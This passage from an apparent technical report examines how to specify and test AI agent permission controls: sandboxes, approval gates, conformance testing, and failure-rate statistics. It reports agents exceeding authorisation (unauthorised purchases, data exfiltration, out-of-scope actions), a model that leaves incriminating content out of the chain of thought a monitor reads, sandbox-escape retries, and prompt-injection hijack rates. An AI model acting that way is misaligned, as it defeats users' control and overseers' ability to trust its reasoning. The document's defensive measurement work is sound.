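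The specification must also include the sandbox's own scope. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which still depend on permission rules. The most common mistake, according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. By default, Claude can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and Anthropic notes that an allow rule or bypassPermissions mode can approve the retry without a prompt. A strict setting turns off these retries, and without it the formula above is false. Even with it, a sandboxed command can still delete the user's project, because the working directory is normally inside W.

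Agents vary widely in how many of these layers they have. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them coding agents. At one extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent had only limits on cost and on the number of steps, so there would be almost no permission function to write down. At the other, Codex combined policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms.

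### Security rules that no setting can express

Developers often put security rules in `CLAUDE.md`, the file of standing instructions Claude reads when it starts work. These rules are not part of the permission system. R. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of them could be, using 481 such files from public code repositories.

A program extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged that 144, or 16.6%, had a matching built-in control in Claude Code. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the model's answers. The strictest standard required a control to cover the rule's action, target, condition and approver without also blocking many safe actions, and 4.4% of the security rules had a control that met it (95% confidence interval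 2.6% to 6.7%). One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%. The share with a matching control is therefore between about 4% and 16%, depending mainly on what counts as a match.

Much of the gap arises because the function d can enforce a rule only if the rule's condition is among its inputs. "Do not run rails credentials" names a command, so a deny rule can block it. "Never commit secrets or tokens" depends on file contents, which no permission rule inspects. Other instructions depend on whether someone has approved an action elsewhere, or on the state of another system.

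The strict standard is debatable. It excluded the instruction to run `npm publish` only when making a release, because a permission rule can't check whether a release is being made. But an ask rule would stop Claude each time and let the developer decide, and many teams would accept that as enforcement.

A rule's wording did not indicate whether a control existed. By the model's count, 23% of the rules with "never" had a matching control, compared with 19% of those with "do not" and 7% of those with "must". Developers get no indication of whether any software will apply a rule they write.

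Yan's figures cover only the rules that the word search found, which were about two thirds of the total in a separate check of 50 complete files. The files came from a search limited to 1,000 results, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. A rule without a matching control may also have other protection, since Yan left out hooks because they require code and couldn't see what checks a team ran elsewhere. In auto mode the classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, so a second model may act on a rule that the first one doesn't follow, but this still depends on how a model behaves.

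The study also shows how easily a careful reader can get a specification wrong. Before labelling, the researchers made a reference table of Claude Code's controls, and a later audit found that one entry was backwards. The entry, which no label had relied on, described a setting that gives tools access to more directories as one that restricts their access.

### Proofs that agents don't yet have

Research proposals for agent permissions often include formal rules, but not proofs that software applies them correctly. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own policies. Eleven based their policies on formal methods, such as typed languages or the temporal logic described earlier, and twelve enforced policies deterministically. Two included a formal analysis of their architecture, but none of the 21 verified the code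 that enforces the policies.

Michael and Roesner argue that verification is worth the effort because enforcement code is a small part of an agent, so a proof about it would protect users from mistakes in the rest, which is much larger. Claude Code's documentation supports this argument only in part. The six steps are short enough to prove correct in an afternoon, but the rules for matching commands and paths run to many pages and change between versions. A proof would have to include these rules, because an error in matching defeats a permission rule as surely as an error in the order of the steps.

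*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2024) describes how Amazon spent four years rebuilding the engine that decides whether to allow requests to its cloud, using Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The new engine behaves like the old one, runs three times as fast and handles a billion requests per second. Verified enforcement is therefore possible at very large scale, though these policies are simpler than most instructions in a `CLAUDE.md` file.

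Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They could observe whether each agent behaved as its settings suggested but could not inspect its internals, so the finding about unverified enforcement covers only the 21 proposals.

Claude's chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude created a draft email without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. The setting's name suggests that d gives Ask, but the observed result was Run. The researchers found no way to prevent this except by cutting off the tool entirely.

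In chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. A user who had learned from chat mode that ChatGPT asks before it accesses their email would lose that protection by switching to agent mode.

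## Testing the software against the specification

A proof about the function d covers a product only if the product computes d. Michael and Roesner tried out the "Needs approval" setting in Claude's chatbot and found that the chatbot did not follow it. Conformance testing makes such trials systematic. To look for disagreements between a product and its written specification, a tester derives tests from the specification, runs them on the product and gives each run a verdict.

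### What it means to conform

The tester first needs to define when a product agrees with its specification. According to *Time for Quiescence* (2025), both researchers and companies use the input-output conformance relation (ioco), which Tretmans introduced in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs and Repetitive Quiescence* (1996). A product conforms if, after any history that the specification covers, it does only what the specification allows at that point. Silence, written δ, counts as something a product can do.

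The hypothetical assistant that promises to ask before deleting files could have this specification:

| History so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| Request to delete a file | Question or refusal |
| Request, question | Silence |
| Request, question, "yes" | Deletion |
| Request, question, "no" | Silence |

In symbols, for an implementation i and a specification s,

i ioco s ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Straces(s): out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

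Here σ is a history of inputs, outputs and silences, Straces(s) is the set of histories that s covers, and out(i after σ) is the set of things i might do next. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) gives the relation in this form and adds the assumption that the implementation never refuses an input. A user can click a button at any moment, and the product has to react, even if only by ignoring the click.

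An assistant that deletes the file while its question is still on the screen does not conform, because deletion is not in {δ}. An assistant that does nothing after a "yes" does not conform either, because δ is not in {deletion}. But an assistant that refuses every request does conform, because {refusal} is a subset of {question, refusal}. *Talking quiescence* (2012) has similar examples of correct implementations that omit some permitted behaviour. Passing a conformance test is therefore evidence that a product stays within its limits, but little evidence that it is useful.

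To derive a test, the tester follows the table. At each point the tester either sends an input that the specification covers or waits to see what the product does. If the product does something outside the allowed set, the tester records a fail. Otherwise the tester can stop at any point and record a pass.

Tests derived this way are sound, meaning a conforming product never fails them. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) calls a test suite exhaustive if every product that doesn't conform fails at least one test. Exhaustiveness is much harder to achieve, because if the longest test has 50 steps, a product could behave correctly for 50 steps and go wrong on the next one. No finite suite can rule this out unless the tester can assume something about the product's inner workings, such as a limit on how many states it has.

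A pass also doesn't establish how the software behaves in cases the specification omits. The table has no row for a user closing the window while the question is on the screen, so an assistant that deleted the file when that happened would still conform.

Silence is hard to test because nobody can wait forever. *Time for Quiescence* models it with a time-out, after which the tester concludes that the product will do nothing. With a ten-second time-out, an assistant that deletes the file thirty seconds after the tester answers "no" will pass.

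Tretmans later came to regard ioco as too strict for realistic testing from outside (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019, *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*). Suppose the documentation leaves open whether a reopened conversation is in plan mode, and describes the "approve" button only for plan mode. Under ioco, the product must follow that description even if it has reopened the conversation in another mode. A weaker relation, uioco, allows any response to the button in that case. The two relations give the same verdicts for deterministic models, in which the history fixes the state. The function d gives one result for each call, so for permission rules the choice between the relations matters only where the documentation is ambiguous.

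### Running a model and the product side by side

A tester can write out the allowed results by hand for four histories, but not for millions. In differential testing, a program generates random inputs and sends each one to both the product and an executable model of the specification. The model's answer serves as the oracle, the result the product is checked against. If the answers differ, the product or the model is wrong, or both are.

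*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon tests its policy language Cedar this way. The model is the Lean program used for the proofs about Cedar. The Rust program that customers run is about nine times as long, partly because it includes optimisations and more helpful error messages. Amazon runs each test for six hours a day, and most of the tests generate millions of random inputs in that time.

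The tests had found 21 bugs by the time of the paper. Ten were disagreements between the Lean model and the Rust program. Direct tests of the Rust program's general properties found the other 11. One such property is that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

Some disagreements did not come from bugs in the Rust program. In one, the Lean model wrongly rejected "::", a valid network address. In another, the two programs measured the length of text differently, because "length" can mean the number of bytes or the number of characters. The developers decided that the length feature would confuse users and removed it before release. Differential testing can therefore also expose an unclear specification.

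Purely random inputs test very little. If a program invents a policy, a list of users and a request independently, the policy will usually refer to things that don't exist, and the test will mostly exercise error handling. Cedar's developers instead generate a description of an application first, and then policies and requests that fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in one generator's policies were just "true" or "false". The developers added another generator, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

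Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that these tests missed. Three appeared only with inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed input or checks for it, and three were in functions that the tests did not cover. One of the nine was in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. An error there could give the wrong person access. The developers found another bug, which could make Cedar's policy validator run forever, only when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

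A tester could compare Claude Code with the function d in the same way, using random rules, modes and tool calls. Cedar's experience suggests generating the rules and calls together. A random web address almost never matches a random deny rule, so generating them separately would probably have missed the bug where WebFetch rules never matched a subdomain. A generator that wrote a rule for `*.example.com` and then requested a page from a subdomain of example.com would have found it immediately.

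The model would have to be based on the documentation, not the code, and the tester would need to replace Claude with a script so that the harness receives exactly the chosen call.

### Six agent frameworks and the meaning of "stop"

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, used scripted calls to test whether agents stop when a person tells them to. Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested six open-source agent frameworks, which are libraries that programmers use to build agents. He began by writing down four clauses that a user would expect to hold:

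- **Approval:** no action that is subject to approval runs between the pause and the user's decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never runs.
- **Resumption:** when a paused run continues, each action runs at most once.
- **Cancellation:** once the caller sees that a run has stopped, whether through cancellation or a time limit, none of its actions takes effect.

An action counts as having run once the tool can no longer undo it, for example when the tool hands an email over for delivery.

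Before running anything, Khan defined what would count as a violation of each clause. He then wrote the smallest programs that could show one. They use ordinary functions in place of a language model, and each tool adds a line to a log at the moment its action becomes irrevocable. From the log, Khan could tell how many times an action ran and whether it ran before or after the user's decision. He tested pinned versions of the frameworks and got identical verdicts in at least three separate computing environments.

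| Framework and version | Parallel action waits during approval pause | No repeated action on resumption | No action after cancellation | No action after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
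| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Fail | Pass |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed the approval test. They fail when an agent does two things at once. One branch of the program pauses to ask for approval, but the framework doesn't pause the other branch, which can act before the user answers. If the user then says no, it's too late to stop that action. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of this count.

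Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step, to find out when the failure occurs. LangGraph works in rounds and runs parallel branches in the same round. All 577 actions that shared a round with the approval step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the approval step on its own path. So LangGraph does hold a refund placed directly after the approval step, but it doesn't hold actions that run in the same round as that step.

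When a run resumes, both versions of LangGraph restart the paused step from the beginning, so an action taken in that step before the pause runs twice. The three other frameworks Khan tested for this keep completed work.

Cancellation failed for at least one kind of tool in each of the six frameworks. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool that Python could interrupt stopped properly, but a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. Few people would think to include the way a tool is written among the settings to test.

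The timeout results depend heavily on the definition that Khan fixed in advance, under which a framework fails if it reports a timeout and the action takes effect afterwards. CrewAI passed because it reported the timeout only after the action had finished. This means an action can overrun the user's time limit, and Khan recorded that behaviour separately. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so their failures concern a limit set by the surrounding program.

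### Why the test left out the model

A test with a live model could easily have missed the approval failure, which occurs only if the agent starts an action in parallel with the approval request. Khan also ran live models, and DeepSeek's never requested the two together in 300 runs. A tester using only that model would have recorded 300 passes for LangGraph, even though LangGraph fails whenever the two are requested together.

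With scripted calls, the tester creates the combination on purpose and the result depends only on the framework, so one violation is enough to refute the clause. When a live agent misbehaves, someone still has to work out whether the model or the framework caused it. Khan's main tests also need no account with an AI company, so other people can repeat them cheaply.

Scripted calls can't show how often models trigger the failure, so Khan connected four models to LangGraph and tested each one 100 times on each of three tasks. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

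| Model | Runs with an action during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

In every run where a model requested the combination, the action went ahead during the pause. Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js, with 121 and 143 failures in 300 runs. Again, the action went ahead every time the model requested the combination.

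The overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Khan picked three tasks that tended to provoke parallel requests. His workflow also put the consequential action on a branch beside the approval step, where LangGraph doesn't protect it. In his tasks, combining a consequential action with a harmless lookup in the same set of requests triggered the failure. He found no such combination in τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations, where two models made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action.

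But whether a model requests one action at a time depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The models tested are older, and newer ones may behave differently. The scripted results don't depend on the model, though a later version of a framework could change them.

### Guarantees that nobody wrote down

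The developers of these frameworks never published Khan's four clauses, so one could object that he tested the frameworks against promises the developers had not made. Letting other branches continue while one waits is a reasonable design, and is the reason for having branches.

Khan agrees that the guarantees are only implied, by the names of the controls, the documentation and common advice to programmers, but he argues that users have reason to expect more than the controls deliver. LangGraph's documentation describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which he says suggests that the whole graph pauses and not just one branch. One of LangGraph's maintainers has also opened an issue about the lack of a proper barrier when several approvals are pending. Khan found no documentation warning that parallel actions continue during a pause. He leaves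 it to the maintainers to decide whether each case is a bug or a design choice, since a rejection that comes too late doesn't help the user either way.

This reply works well for LangGraph but less well for the other frameworks, whose documentation Khan doesn't quote. The maintainer's issue concerns how LangGraph handles answers to several open questions. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, and none describes an action that ran while the user was deciding. LangGraph's documentation discloses that a resumed step restarts from the beginning, so a tester working from it would have to record the repeated actions as expected behaviour.

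Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, and a parallel action ran during the approval pause there too. He did not count this as a broken expectation because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others. The same behaviour can therefore be a fault in one product and correct in another, depending on their documentation. When a claim is based on a name or an example, the tester should mark it as implied and ask the developer to confirm or deny it before reporting a failure.

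### A gate outside the framework

Khan also proposes a repair called SoundGate, a small separate program that must approve every tool action before the action runs. SoundGate holds each action until the user decides. It blocks actions that the user has rejected, that have already run or that belong to a cancelled run. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none ran during the pause.

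The repair works only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, it can act without permission. The operating system can block such a tool from the network so that it fails visibly. Actions through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

Khan used differential testing to check that SoundGate follows its specification. He gave the gate and an executable version of its formal model the same 12 million random operations, in 200,000 sequences, and found no divergence. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is one in four million operations. Because operations in the same sequence are not fully independent, it is more cautious to count whole sequences, which gives a limit of about one failing sequence in 67,000. Both limits apply only to operations generated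 in the same way.

Khan planted five errors in SoundGate to check that the comparison could find differences between the software and the specification. An exhaustive comparison on a small version, with 729 states and 20 possible operations in each, detected four. The fifth matters only when a decision and a cancellation arrive at almost the same time, and Khan caught it with a tool that tries different orders of events.

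### Conformance suites in current use

AI companies and open-source projects already run public conformance suites, but mainly to check compatibility. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* tests clients, such as coding agents, and the servers that offer them tools. Carleton (2026), a maintainer of the protocol who works at Anthropic, said such tests are meant to ensure that software libraries implement the specification "in a way that's compatible with each other". The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 was the first to require conformance tests as part of its process for changes. Carleton's September talk also introduced hosted tests for clients and servers already in use.

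Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* normally requires a proposal to change the protocol to have a test before it can become final. Security recommendations are exempt if they concern how to harden a program and not the messages it exchanges. This exemption matters for safety because it would probably cover a recommendation that a client ask its user before running a tool, since the server cannot see whether the client asked.

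The suite does have a group of tests called "auth", which presumably check how clients and servers handle authorisation. Authorisation is a security property, and these tests seem to be the closest the suite comes to testing a safety guarantee. But a client could handle authorisation correctly and still run every tool without its user's approval. Khan's approval test addresses that gap more directly, and he argues that framework developers should ship tests like it with their software.

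Published scores also need careful reading. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, pass rates for the protocol's official software libraries leave out pending, skipped, experimental and disputed tests. A library can therefore score 100% while one of its failures is still in dispute.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a further conformance question is whether a model behaves the same on every host. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, created a public test after finding that Kimi K2's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors". According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. This is a form of differential testing in which the official service replaces the formal model.

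A host can run the right weights and still get different results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, about its model-serving software, recommends using copies of Kimi K2 that have an updated chat template, the format that turns a conversation into text for the model. Moonshot found that incorrect settings for how the model selects words caused many of the unusual scores users reported.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader suite. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks: whether the host enforces the required settings, how well the model reads text in images, how it handles other visual input, whether long mathematical answers stay accurate, whether tool calls are correct, and how well it completes programming tasks. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

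None of the six tests measures a safety property. A host could pass them all while its copy of the model refused fewer harmful requests than the official one, for instance because compressing the weights had affected refusals more than arithmetic. Moonshot could add a check that sends harmful requests to both services and compares the refusal rates. Because a model's answers vary, the check would need to send each request several times and use an agreed limit on how far the rates may differ.

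## Measuring model behaviour in each mode

Before running a comparison of refusal rates like the one Moonshot could add, testers need to decide how many requests to send and how large a difference to tolerate. Any guarantee that depends on a trained model needs similar decisions, because it holds only at some rate. The guarantee therefore has to include that rate, the kind of request and the configuration, for example "in each mode, fewer than 1% of requests about self-harm get a harmful answer".

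### How many clean runs support a low failure rate

The 3/n limit on SoundGate's failure rate comes from a short calculation, which works for models too. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p, and the tester sees no failures in n independent runs. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out every value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is the solution of

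(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs the exact limit is 0.994%, so they support "below 1%" at 95% confidence. Supporting "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000.

If the tester sees one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs about 470 runs to support a claim of "below 1%". With two failures, it becomes 6.3, and the tester needs about 630 runs. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance and report every batch. Someone who discards each batch of 300 that contains a failure and starts again has about a 40% chance of getting a clean batch within ten tries, even if the model fails 1% of the time.

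The runs also have to be independent. Sending 30 prompts ten times each produces 300 answers, but if each prompt either always fails or never does, the tester has learned about only 30 prompts, and the limit is about 10%. Sending 300 different prompts once each is a better way to learn about a kind of request. The limit then applies only to requests like those 300, so a tester who wrote only polite English prompts has no limit for angry prompts or Portuguese ones.

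### The cost of testing many modes

A covering array for the eight-setting model of Claude Code has at least 30 configurations. Suppose a product fails 1% of the time in all 30, and the tester runs 300 prompts in each. Each configuration has about a 5% chance of producing no failures, so there is a 78% chance that at least one will wrongly appear to have a failure rate below 1%.

To be 95% confident in all 30 limits at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, giving each configuration 0.05/30, or 1 in 600. Since ln 600 is about 6.4, the limit for each becomes 6.4/n. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 640 clean runs per configuration, or 19,200 in all.

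Supporting a claim about the average failure rate takes far fewer runs than supporting one about each configuration. If all 300 runs are clean, ten in each of the 30 configurations, they support an average failure rate below 1%. But ten clean runs in a single configuration rule out only failure rates above 26% there. If one configuration fails 20% of the time and the other 29 never fail, the average is 0.7%, and the tester has an 11% chance of seeing no failures at all. A report that publishes an average should therefore also give the failure rate for the worst configuration and the number of runs in each.

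The worst observed failure rate is partly due to chance. If all 30 configurations fail 1% of the time and each gets 300 runs, at least one will probably show seven or more failures, a rate of at least 2.3%. The tester should rerun the apparent worst mode with new prompts before reporting that it is worse than the others.

Developers can avoid duplicate tests by checking which configurations differ in how they run the model. If a phone app and a website send identical text to the same model with the same settings and filters, developers can test them as one configuration. Outsiders usually can't see what the app and the website send, so they have to test both.

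### Comparing two modes with the same prompts

To test whether an agent mode is less safe than a chat mode, a tester should send the same prompts to both. Some prompts are much harder than others, and using the same set removes that source of variation. For example, the tester might send the same 1,000 prompts to each mode.

| | Agent mode passes | Agent mode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode passes | 968 | 12 |
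| Chat mode fails | 2 | 18 |

Chat mode fails on 20 of the 1,000 prompts and agent mode fails on 30. Only the 14 prompts with different results help to tell the modes apart. Of these, 12 fail only in agent mode and 2 fail only in chat mode. If the modes were equally safe, each of the 14 would be equally likely to fail in either, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 1.3% of the time (McNemar's test). If each mode were tested on a different set of 1,000 prompts, a gap at least as large as 20 to 30 would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

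A small test will miss most differences between two modes, so finding no significant difference doesn't establish that they are equally safe. To support the claim that the agent mode is no worse than the chat mode, the tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in failures. The claim passes only if the upper confidence limit on the increase is below the margin. In the example, the increase is 1 percentage point and its upper 95% confidence limit is 1.6 points. The claim fails with a margin of 1 point and passes with a margin of 2, so a company that chose the margin after seeing the data could get either result.

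If ψ is the share of prompts whose results differ between the modes and δ is the margin, the number of prompts needed is roughly

n ≈ 6.2 ψ/δ²

With ψ at 1.4% and a margin of 1 percentage point, the tester needs about 870 prompts to give two equally safe modes an 80% chance of passing. Without pairing, and with failure rates of 2.5%, the tester would need about 3,000 prompts in each mode.

The same design works for text and voice if the tester reads the written prompts aloud, and for full and compressed weights if the sampling settings match. Chat and agent modes also need matching criteria for what counts as a pass. An agent can carry out an action and then refuse in its final message, so the tester has to check its actions as well as that message.

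### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Reading 19,200 answers carefully is impractical, so testers usually have another model judge them. These models make mistakes. Moshood and colleagues could confirm only 19 of 312 flagged failures.

Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will flag a share q = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

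p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a judge flags 3% of answers as failures in both chat mode and agent mode, and catches 90% of real failures in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of good chat answers but 0.5% of good agent transcripts, the true failure rate is 1.1% in chat mode and 2.8% in agent mode, a large difference that the uncorrected figures don't show. The tester needs people to label a sample of passes and failures from each mode, because a judge that works well on short chats may miss failures in a long agent transcript.

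Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the judge misses half of the real failures, 300 runs with no flags support a failure rate below 2% rather than below 1%.

This problem may affect a prominent result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and had a judge read its chain of thought, or written reasoning. The judge flagged about 53% fewer serious problems for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the judge caught 80% of Sol's problems and only 60% of Astra's, for example, the true reduction would be about 37%. The improvement could still be real, but estimating its size requires knowing how well the judge works on each model.

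### Published rates that differ by configuration

OpenAI also put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default for users.

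| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

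The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's. Sol did slightly better than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna without the policy (18.8% against 19.7%) but slightly worse with it (8.0% against 7.2%), so somebody choosing between them on the first pair of figures might have picked the wrong one for ordinary use. Astra's small increases in data exfiltration and service disruption may be chance, but readers can't check because the percentages appear without the number of runs. As with OpenAI's other Astra evaluations, the rates don't represent ordinary use.

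Prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file tries to redirect an agent, produces some of the largest differences between modes. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with extended thinking on and safeguards off, and in 0.5% with safeguards on. With thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. That result supports only the claim that attacks would succeed in fewer than 2.3% of such environments, so on its own it is weak evidence that turning off thinking makes the agent safer.

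A result of zero successful attacks needs to be presented with the scope of the test. For example, The Decoder reports that the successor model, Claude Opus 5, also had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but that in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

The number of attempts can change the result as much as the surface does. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt on a graphical interface with thinking on and safeguards off. After 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after only eight attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break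 than others. Testers therefore have to measure the risk from a persistent attacker, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

Published tests also differ in which product they measure. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic decided test by test whether to use the version with safeguards or the version without them, and noted its choice. Most benchmark scores on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page come from the highest available reasoning effort with safeguards on. Many users choose lower effort to save time or money, so those scores don't measure the model at the settings they use.

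When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, most Claude apps send it to a different model. Cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and biology questions go to Opus 5. API customers have to configure this switch themselves. A tester who sends the same biology questions through the app and the API may therefore be comparing two models without knowing it, and should record which model gave each answer.

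### Short and long conversations

Researchers from the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions that affect teenagers. According to the nonprofit's report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the chatbots often responded appropriately to a single clear message. But in longer conversations, where symptoms emerged gradually, the chatbots missed warning signs and their performance "degraded dramatically".

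The test used models from 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ran on teen accounts, but Claude, which requires users to be adults, had no protections for teenagers. The results are therefore better evidence of how conversation length affects each product than of which product is safest.

A long conversation also contains more replies that could go wrong. If a model fails in 1% of its replies regardless of what came before, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one failure. To find out whether a model gets worse as a conversation continues, a tester has to compare the failure rates of early and late replies. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies, so a parent reading a score of 99% might not realise how many conversations could include a bad reply.

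### When a classifier replaces the user's approval

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Neither error rate means much without the other, because a classifier that blocked everything would never miss a dangerous action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, which errs towards blocking, checks each action. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before making a final decision.

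| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", because those 52 actions came from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The rates also cover only what reaches the classifier, which doesn't review file edits inside the project.

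Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who had turned off all prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully. However, users approve 93% of prompts, which suggests that many users don't read them carefully.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how well people supervise agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the agent's task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

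The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). These figures imply that about 40% of the overreach got past the people who approved each action, compared with 46% for automated review and 60% for standing rules. Human approval is therefore a much weaker baseline than perfect detection. The rules did badly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in that group. Yan compares the designs as complete systems because they differed in several ways at once. The results may not apply to programmers using coding agents.

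### Why three checkers approved most out-of-scope actions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured much higher miss rates than Anthropic had. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded each action sent to the checker, the model that approves or blocks actions. Each task had a reference answer listing the objects the agent was allowed to change, and any action outside that list counted as out of scope.

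| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

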